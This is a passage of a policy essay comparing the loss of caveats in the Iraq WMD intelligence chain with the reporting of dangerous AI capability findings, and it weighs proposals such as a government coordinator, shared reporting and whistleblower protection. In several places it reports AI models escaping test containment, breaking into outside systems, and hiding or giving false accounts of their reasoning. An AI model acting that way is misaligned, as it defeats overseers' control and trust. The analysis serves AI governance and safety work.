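| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | Reporting from "a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
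| October 2001 | Report by CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, head of the CIA, to senators | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |
| February 2003 | Colin Powell, secretary of state, to the UN Security Council | The United States has "firsthand descriptions" of mobile weapons factories |

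The October estimate attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three had supplied one each. The estimate also called him "credible". The analysts apparently meant his story was technically plausible, but a policymaker would have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy.

One of the other three sources had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service warned that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his, which its text did not always make obvious. They began using the report again in July, and both the October estimate and Powell's speech drew on it. A Defense HUMINT manager who knew about the warning attended two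 meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that one of its claims came from this source.

A similar change took place between two groups of analysts working on chemical weapons. Specialists in satellite pictures saw many truck shipments that were possibly chemical munitions, and the weapons analysts concluded that Iraq was moving large quantities of them. If the specialists were wrong about one truck, they were probably wrong about the others for the same reason, so the number of trucks added little evidence. The October estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, compared with 10 to 100 tonnes earlier in 2002.

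### Where the warnings about Curveball stopped

The CIA's weapons analysts received several of the early warnings and discounted them. By early 2001 they knew that the Germans could not find Curveball and had described him as "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, although the service was inclined to believe much of what he said. The October estimate mentioned none of this.

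The most serious warning came around the time of that estimate. Over lunch, the CIA manager responsible for relations with the Germans asked one of their officials for access to Curveball. According to the manager, the official replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny all this in public. The manager said he reported the conversation to three offices. He did not know how much depended on Curveball, and said he thought the conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

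On 19 December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, held a meeting to settle whether the agency should rely on Curveball. One of the manager's subordinates argued that it should not. A weapons analyst, whom the assistant considered the "master" of the case, argued just as strongly that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The assistant's summary for McLaughlin stated that American intelligence had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review", and listed five reasons. Further down, it acknowledged "legitimate questions" about his truthfulness and said the Germans might be downgrading their opinion of him.

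The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed in writing and as it rose through the CIA. The subordinate, for example, recalled telling the meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball, but had written beforehand that Curveball might have been "embellishing, a bit".

Accounts of the last few days before Powell's speech conflict. The manager said he deleted Curveball's material from a draft and told McLaughlin that the source could be a fabricator. By his account, McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and his official calendar did not show one. But two colleagues remembered the manager describing the conversation around that time, and a third recalled sending a written summary of his concerns to McLaughlin's office. The commission was confident that McLaughlin heard some doubts, though perhaps not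 the full case. The manager also said he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. Tenet denied it, and there is less evidence either way.

The CIA's station in Germany warned in writing on 27 January that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. A week later, McLaughlin's assistant asked where Curveball was and what the likely reaction in Germany would be after the speech. By then McLaughlin's office was at least partly concerned with whether Curveball might embarrass the United States, rather than whether he was telling the truth.

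The commission found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts on to Powell. The omission probably mattered, because Powell and his staff were spending days removing questionable claims from the speech. He might still have kept this claim if he had heard the doubts and the analysts had defended it.

The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and by then the agency had travel records showing he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. It withdrew his reports in May, more than four years after the first one.

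### The British 45-minute claim

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Its best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, rested on a vague report from SIS and changed twice before publication.

| Version | Time needed | What would be ready | How firmly stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intelligence report | 20 minutes on average, 45 at most | Munitions moved into place for an attack | A source's claim |
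| JIC assessment, 9 September | 20 to 45 minutes | Munitions with military units, ready to fire | "Intelligence also indicates" |
| Government dossier, 24 September | 45 minutes | "Weapons", deployable after an order to use them | "We judge" |

Leaving out the average of 20 minutes made the dossier's claim slightly less alarming. The more important omission was already in the JIC assessment. Its drafters did not know exactly which munitions the source meant, but had concluded that he was probably describing battlefield munitions moving from nearby stores to the units that would fire them. They left this judgement out of both the assessment and the dossier.

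The claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes described an ordinary military capability, but it looked like an extraordinary threat without the caveat that it referred to battlefield weapons. The Butler Review noted that a well-organised unit might hope to move its munitions faster than that. Some newspapers thought the claim covered ballistic missiles. The Prime Minister, Tony Blair, said he learned only after the war that it should have referred to battlefield weapons.

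Specialists had objected to the wording before publication. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, put his concerns in writing five days before the dossier came out, the day after he returned from leave. His staff accepted that the claim could be included but wanted it to say "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", according to a passage reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry.

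The Butler Review concluded that Jones was right and that neither document should have included the claim without explaining what it referred to. The government later conceded that the presentation of the claim had "allowed speculation as to its exact meaning", as the Iraq Inquiry records. SIS has since come to doubt one of the people who passed on the original report.

The change of audience made these omissions worse. The JIC had written its September assessment partly for military planners, who need to prepare for the worst plausible case. A planner told that chemical shells might be ready in 45 minutes issues protective suits and loses little if the report is wrong, but a member of the public may take the same claim as a reason to go to war.

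The dossier also left out general warnings about the evidence. In March 2002 the JIC had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". Blair told Parliament in September that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The Butler Review thought this description might have given people too much confidence in the dossier, according to PBS (2004). The agencies had received more reports since March, but not nearly enough to justify Blair's description.

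### The report that Jones could not see

Jones also objected to the dossier's certainty that Iraq was still producing chemical weapons. His managers told him that another report justified this certainty, but he was not allowed to read it. The report had come on 11 September from what SIS called "a new source on trial". SIS hoped for much more from this informant and was anxious to protect him, so it showed the report to only a few senior people.

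None of them had the expertise of Jones's branch. The JIC therefore approved the stronger wording with no reason to suspect that the relevant specialists had never examined the evidence for it. The head of SIS did tell Blair on 12 September that the source was unproven. The Butler Review suspected that the source still received too much weight because the government was so eager for evidence. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003 as unreliable.

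### Pressure, assumptions or the chain

The inquiries disagreed more about which failure mattered most than about what went wrong. The WMD Commission mainly blamed poor evidence and the analysts' assumptions. After discovering in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, the agencies reasonably assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons again. Analysts grew so sure of this that they in effect demanded proof to the contrary.

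Most American intelligence agencies believed Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The tubes matched ones in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more careful and said it had no definitive evidence that the tubes had a nuclear purpose. The British dossier kept that caveat but left out that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering to work in a centrifuge.

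The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the American assessments. Every analyst it asked denied altering a judgement because of such pressure, though analysts might be reluctant to admit it or might not notice the influence. The commission was also "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence", according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, so it could not clear the White House of exaggerating what it received.

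The Carnegie Endowment (2005) thought the most damning evidence was the treatment of two CIA analysts, who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. The episode shows that criticising an important source could damage a career, but it cannot explain the October estimate, because at least one of the analysts raised these doubts after the invasion. CIA analysts also told the commission that their managers were slow to disown Curveball partly because of how doing so would look to the agency's leaders and to officials "downtown".

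The Acronym Institute's summary of Britain's Butler Review reports no deliberate distortion by politicians and describes the blame as collective. It also lists "over-reliance" on Iraqi dissidents among the findings, but the review rejected this as a major cause of Britain's errors. The review put more weight on long chains of informants, reliable agents who answered questions outside their knowledge, and weak checks by SIS. One witness said that a reorganisation in the 1990s had put the people who checked sources under team leaders responsible for producing reports. The head of SIS replied that the aim was to make those leaders responsible for accuracy too, but accepted that the service did not have enough experienced staff at the time.

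Lord Hutton, a judge who investigated the death of a government weapons expert, thought suggestions from Blair's press staff about the dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" the JIC's chairman, according to Peter Hennessy's account for the British Academy. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that since late 2001, ministers' public statements had been more certain than the JIC's assessments. In its summary, the inquiry also found that the government's own urgency and certainty had increased the demand for a dossier.

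American agencies raised their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, well before the push for war, so political pressure cannot have started the error. The analysts' assumptions best explain why they believed Curveball. But Powell knew nothing of the doubts, and the British public did not learn that the 45-minute claim probably applied to battlefield munitions, because caveats were not passed on. Pressure probably did the most damage at the end, when British ministers needed a persuasive public case. The Butler Review found that their decision in early 2002 to take stronger action against Iraq was not based on new intelligence.

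Even if every caveat had reached leaders, they would probably still have heard that Iraq had biological weapons, because most analysts believed it. But they would also have heard that the judgement depended heavily on one man whom no CIA analyst had interviewed.

### Remedies, and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is a better description of the source. Instead of "credible", the October estimate could have stated that nearly all the reports came from one informant, that the United States had no direct access to him, and that his handlers found him unstable. None of this would have identified him. The Defense HUMINT Service now attaches a warning to each report from a known fabricator. But the WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way to find every briefing that relied on a withdrawn report.

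The October estimate expressed "high confidence" in its judgements about biological and chemical weapons and "moderate confidence" in its judgement about the nuclear programme, and all three were wrong. Three judgements are too few to test such labels in general. But a minister who sees only the label also learns how sure the analysts feel without learning that they might change their minds if one informant turned out to be lying.

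Even when an agency recorded its dissent, the next document could easily omit it. In October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it seriously doubted documents purportedly showing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked about Iraq's nuclear programme in January 2003, CIA analysts cited attempts to buy African uranium without mentioning those doubts.

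The Butler Review recommended that the JIC state serious gaps in the evidence next to its main judgements, rather than leaving them in the body of the paper. It also proposed letting defence analysts take their concerns to an independent official. Jones's case suggests that this would help only if the official could see the secret evidence.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 has set common standards for American intelligence analysts since 2007. It requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The 2015 version assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. It also forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse how likely an event is with how strong the evidence about it is.

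These standards address many of the mistakes of 2002, but it is hard to show that they prevent similar ones, because most intelligence assessments stay secret and nobody can rerun the Iraq estimate under the new rules. Written procedures also work only if people follow them. SIS had introduced a tougher process for evaluating sources by 2001, but lacked the staff to apply it to every case.

There is better evidence for letting specialists see the original material. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One referred to Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The Butler Review praised the operation against AQ Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. British agencies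 decided early in that operation to share all information, however sensitive, among the people working on the case. They uncovered the network, and later discoveries confirmed much of their intelligence. The team also had years to work and some luck, so sharing was not the only reason for its success.

### What carries over to tests of AI models

If a developer describes a dangerous model but will not let anyone else test it, the government is in the position the CIA was in with Curveball. It can check whether the description is plausible, but not whether it is true. Several briefings may not help if they all rely on the developer's own results. A government may also limit a finding to a few senior officials for good security reasons, as SIS did with its new source, and so keep it from the specialists most likely to notice a mistake.

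But a developer can solve this problem much more easily than an intelligence service can, because another team can run the model without putting an informant's life at risk. The CIA waited four years to question Curveball, while Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview within eight days of its announcement. Repeating a test still does not remove every shared assumption, since two teams could both have the model attack an undefended network and overestimate what it would do to a defended one.

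The intelligence on Iraq also involved a different kind of claim from a finding about an AI model's capabilities. The agencies had to establish whether Iraq possessed weapons, and they often inferred this from what it could make. They based their estimate of the chemical stockpile largely on the chemicals and factories that Iraq might have used. Someone testing an AI model is trying to find out what it can do, so a tester who reports that accurately has not made the same mistake. An official could still make it later by turning "the model can help with a weapon" into "terrorists will soon have one".

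The chain of intermediaries made Iraq look more dangerous than it was, so a rule that only sent alarming findings upwards faster would not have helped Powell. Curveball's claims reached senior American policymakers within months of his first interviews, but three years later the doubts about him still had not reached Powell. Evaluators' caveats can also make a danger seem greater or smaller, so an intermediary who wants a particular decision has a motive to pass on only the caveats that support it.

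## Proposals for repairing the chain, and their costs

Most proposals for repairing the chain would send findings to more people, sooner. That would help with a finding that would otherwise never leave a company, but the Iraq case showed that caveats can be lost even when findings move quickly.

### A government coordinator

In June 2024, policy researchers proposed that the US government set up an office to receive dangerous capability findings and alert the people who could act on them. They adapted the idea from cybersecurity, where people who find software flaws report them privately, often through a neutral coordinator, so that the maker can fix them before criminals find out.

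The scheme divides participants into finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders are the developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers who discover what a model can do. The coordinator would collect their reports, decide which are urgent and pass those on to defenders. Each kind of danger would have a standing group of defenders under a named agency, such as the health department for biological weapons and CISA for hacking. The coordinator would handle any danger that no agency was responsible for, such as a model's ability to operate and copy itself without human help.

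A coordinator would address omission and delay, because a finder would no longer need to work out whom to call. One of the researchers' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the Mythos Preview case. In it, a developer discovers before release that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator. CISA checks the claim, and agencies then use the model to repair systems before an adversary gains the same capability. A coordinator with a list of defenders could have briefed power and water companies in spring 2026, though CISA would still have needed earlier access to the model.

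The best evidence for a fixed route comes from intelligence work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979, the NSA was using an automated version to send each message to all its recipients at once. But these results show only that warnings arrived faster, not that they were accurate.

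The coordinator scheme relied partly on the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. The researchers doubted that the order could support a permanent system, because the government had used the same legal power mainly for limited surveys of the defence industry. They wanted Congress to pass a law instead, but it has not done so. A coordinator set up today would therefore depend on voluntary reports and whatever the states chose to forward. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws, not findings about models.

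The office could receive more reports than it can handle. The researchers expected 100 to 1,000 a year and proposed 15 staff, at a total cost of about $8 million. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, or one every four working days. They would have time to read and sort the reports, but not to repeat many tests. Vague rules would make the problem worse, since a company that fears a penalty for staying silent will report everything. The researchers therefore wanted a standard form, agreed thresholds and a small set of labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". California faces a similar problem. Singer and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the choices the state makes in implementing SB 53.

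A label like "Act" gives a conclusion without the evidence, so caveats could be lost at the coordinator too. The proposed form would help because it requires a full account of the tests and their results. It leaves out the model's design and training methods, which a spy would want. A single office could still lose a finding, and then nobody would receive it. The researchers wanted companies to stay free to contact agencies directly, which would preserve a second route.

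### Telling governments and rival developers together

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report to governments, rival developers and selected outside experts. All three would receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and records of incidents and near misses. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. A developer would have to contribute reports in order to receive them.

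With several recipients, no single official can stop a finding from spreading, and the experts can tell a minister if a briefing leaves something out. But every copy is based on the developer's report, so all the recipients would miss anything it omits. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for false reports and independent auditors to detect them.

Sharing near misses might have helped in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems. If OpenAI had told the other companies what one of its teams saw in late May, they could have checked their own test environments. The framework alone could not have made that happen, though, because OpenAI's security leaders did not know what the team had seen.

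Sharing findings more widely also gives them more chances to leak. The findings that Kolt and colleagues would share with rivals include evidence that a model can break cryptographic systems. Under their framework, more companies might have learned about the unpublished weaknesses of 2026, and each would have been another target for spies. Their main answer is to vary what each recipient gets, and they would let a developer describe its most dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies. A developer could similarly share a finding without the method behind it. A rival needs to know what to test for, and a defender needs to know what to repair, but neither needs a working attack. Even then, rivals would learn that the capability is achievable, which might encourage a careless company to pursue it.

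Companies also worry about embarrassment, lawsuits and being the only one to report. Kolt and colleagues propose removing the developer's name from the copies that go to rivals and experts, though readers might guess it from the tests. They would also protect companies from liability for what they report, and have each company pay a deposit that is refunded if it takes part in good faith. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which may help explain the attention to commercial secrets.

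### Results before and after safeguards

A team can test a model before or after its developer adds safeguards. The earlier score indicates what someone could do by stealing the model or getting around the safeguards, while the later score indicates what an ordinary user could do. If a summary omits which version the team tested, readers may be too alarmed or too relaxed.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report test results for their models both with and without safeguards. They could not obtain models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

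| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and a reader who saw only the compliance rates might think o1 as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a stolen copy of o1 would probably be more useful to a criminal. The models are now old, and harmless questions are a weak substitute for testing a model without safeguards, but the argument for reporting both numbers doesn't depend on the exact results.

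Bowen and colleagues found that companies differed in which results they published. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards in place and for versions that seldom refused requests. Anthropic had published results only for versions of its models that seldom refused requests, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place.

Publishing scores for an unprotected model could show thieves which model is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, companies disclose whether a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance and let safety institutes test the unprotected version. Such access would have helped Britain's AISI in September 2026, when it could use Fable 5.1 only with the safeguards that block risky hacking requests. But testing an unprotected model is dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test for which the company had switched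 off some safeguards, so a rule requiring more of these tests would also need to require better containment.

### Reports on a schedule

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy the rules of California, New York and the EU Code. A developer would also write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument that this was safe. Only regulators would see some details, such as signs that an employee might misuse the model.

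Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run AI project, proposes regular reports, plus additional ones after each set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows one of a list of abilities. The additional reports matter because a quarterly deadline has slightly less than an even chance of falling within a period as short as the six weeks that Mythos Preview was used internally. The level of ability that requires a report should be well below the level that requires a halt, so that leaders still have choices when the report reaches them.

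A regular schedule also gives a company less reason to rush its assessment before a launch, an argument that Arnold and Llerena credit to METR and others. But any duty to report results may discourage a company from looking for them. Companies can have a reason not to look even without such a duty, as Merck did with rofecoxib. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for assessments, but a fixed list of tests would soon go out of date, and some companies might stop at the minimum. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. This makes honest reporting less risky for a company, but it also makes it harder to hold any one company responsible.

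Someone also has to check that the tests took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that may eventually help. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. The audits will assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they cannot reveal that a company skipped a test no law required. A software trade association opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were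 still developing.

### Wider triggers, and OpenAI's request to California

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the information would change officials' understanding of the risk. They suggest including unexpected results, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if nobody was hurt. The duty would cover many dangerous capability findings without requiring an incident first. To limit the burden, they would ask for only brief reports on this wide range of events and keep the more onerous disclosures for a narrower one. Agencies could adjust the list by regulation as they learned what was useful.

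On 21 August 2026, OpenAI made a narrower request, asking that SB 53 require monitoring during training and testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly. It would not cover a test in which a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, or the discovery of weaknesses in encryption. A duty to monitor also does not ensure that the state learns of the results unless the law also requires the same conduct to be reported.

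OpenAI had opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The Next Web quotes critics who found the change of position convenient, but also Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill. He welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. OpenAI had itself raised the objection that smaller competitors would struggle with the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls the company telling Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs, while "early-stage teams often cannot". Limiting the duty to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold would answer much of this objection, but would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

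WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that California's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September. SB 53's reporting deadlines apparently did not change. Newsom had meanwhile ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and a revival of parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. In November his office recommended wider incident reporting.

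Wider triggers would send more reports to offices that may have no power to act on them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report that stays in such an office has most of the drawbacks of disclosure and few of the benefits. They want states to share reports with the federal government, and they want governments to hire experts or use outside auditors to interpret the reports. They add that the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

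Most of these proposals focus on what companies must send. The rofecoxib case suggests that the recipient needs a deadline too, since nearly all of the 22-month delay in changing the label came after the FDA had the evidence. A rule giving agencies two weeks to act on a report, forward it, or explain why they have done neither would impose little burden, though an overworked office could comply with a form letter.

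### Legal protection for employees who speak up

Employees can sometimes bypass an intermediary who would have stopped a finding. According to the 2024 proposal for the coordinator scheme, AI company staff had no whistleblower protection and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 now forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires them to provide anonymous reporting channels and tell employees their rights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

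The Act's definition covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the ban as protecting employees and contractors. An engineer on another team who notices a hazard may have to rely on more general employment law. A covered employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. Someone who has only seen a model behave oddly, as OpenAI's staff did in late May, might not meet that test.

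The Act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It also requires a large developer to share anonymous complaints and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, which gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. This helps only if an employee complains, and a quarter may be too long to wait if a launch is close.

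Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broadening a similar test in federal law to protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Technical staff would also have a dissent channel that had to resolve disputes rather than just record them, and a representative who could speak for employees who wanted to stay anonymous. In the argument over Curveball, such a representative could have insisted that the summary include the objections without softening them. But a broader test would also protect more people who are mistaken or have a grudge, and anonymity offers little protection when only five people have seen the result.

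### Employees who went to the press

Some employees have taken their concerns to journalists. On 24 November 2026 Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a story based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and others feared that executives would put profits before safety.

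Neither company denied that employees were worried, at least in the replies as Mills quoted or summarised them. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later it announced the six-week delay to its newest model, though there is no evidence that the story influenced the decision.

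More than two dozen sources are good evidence of serious concern inside the companies, but weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. People who talk to reporters about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the story includes no test scores or numbers of attempts that an outsider could check. The headline also called the models "too powerful to ever release", although the article reported that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

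The press can reach ministers, directors and voters on the same morning, and no agency can shelve the story. But this story doesn't contain enough information for a software maintainer to fix anything. Such coverage is more useful for getting a board or legislature to demand the underlying tests than for replacing them.

### One finding through two chains

Suppose an evaluation team finds that an unreleased model took over the controls of a simulated water treatment plant in 4 of 10 attempts. The team's report contains four caveats:

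- The team had switched off the model's safeguards.
- Nobody was defending the simulated plant.
- The team stopped after ten attempts, and a patient attacker might do better.
- The attack worked on one manufacturer's controller, and the team tried no others.

The figures in this example are illustrative. In the present chain, the finding passes from the team to the safety lead, then to the chief executive, a White House official, CISA and finally the water companies, which makes five handovers. At each handover, a given caveat has an 80% chance of being passed on.

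In the repaired chain, the team fills in a standard form with a required section for caveats. The form goes to the company's reporting officer, then the government coordinator, then CISA, and finally the water companies. A given caveat has a 0.95 probability of surviving each of these four handovers, because the next person would notice an empty section. CISA has access to the model and spends a week repeating the test before it alerts anyone.

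| Recipient | Present chain | Repaired chain |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Company's board | Day 30, in a summary | Day 3, with the full form |
| First federal office | Day 20 | Day 3 |
| CISA | Day 35, with a briefing only | Day 5, with access to the model |
| Water companies and the controller's manufacturer | Day 60 | Day 14 |
| Rival developers | Never | Day 14, without the method of attack |
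| California's emergency office | Day 90, in a quarterly summary | Day 14 |
| Average number of caveats that reach the water companies | 1.3 of 4 | 3.3 of 4 |

An average of 3.1 caveats would survive with the form alone, compared with 1.6 with the shorter route alone. Most of the time saved comes from deciding in advance who should hear about a finding.

The repaired chain also carries a greater risk of leaks. Suppose 60 people in it learn the method of attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that somebody does is about 6%. If CISA also sent the method to 340 people at water companies, the chance would rise to about 33%. The companies should therefore get instructions for protecting their plants, without the method of attack. But they still need to know which controller is vulnerable, and an attacker who learned that would know where to look.

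If the finding is wrong, perhaps because the simulated controller had a fault that real ones don't, the repaired chain could lead hundreds of companies to disconnect working equipment within two weeks. The week CISA spends repeating the test is the main protection against this, but it works only if CISA's staff use a real controller instead of the developer's simulation.
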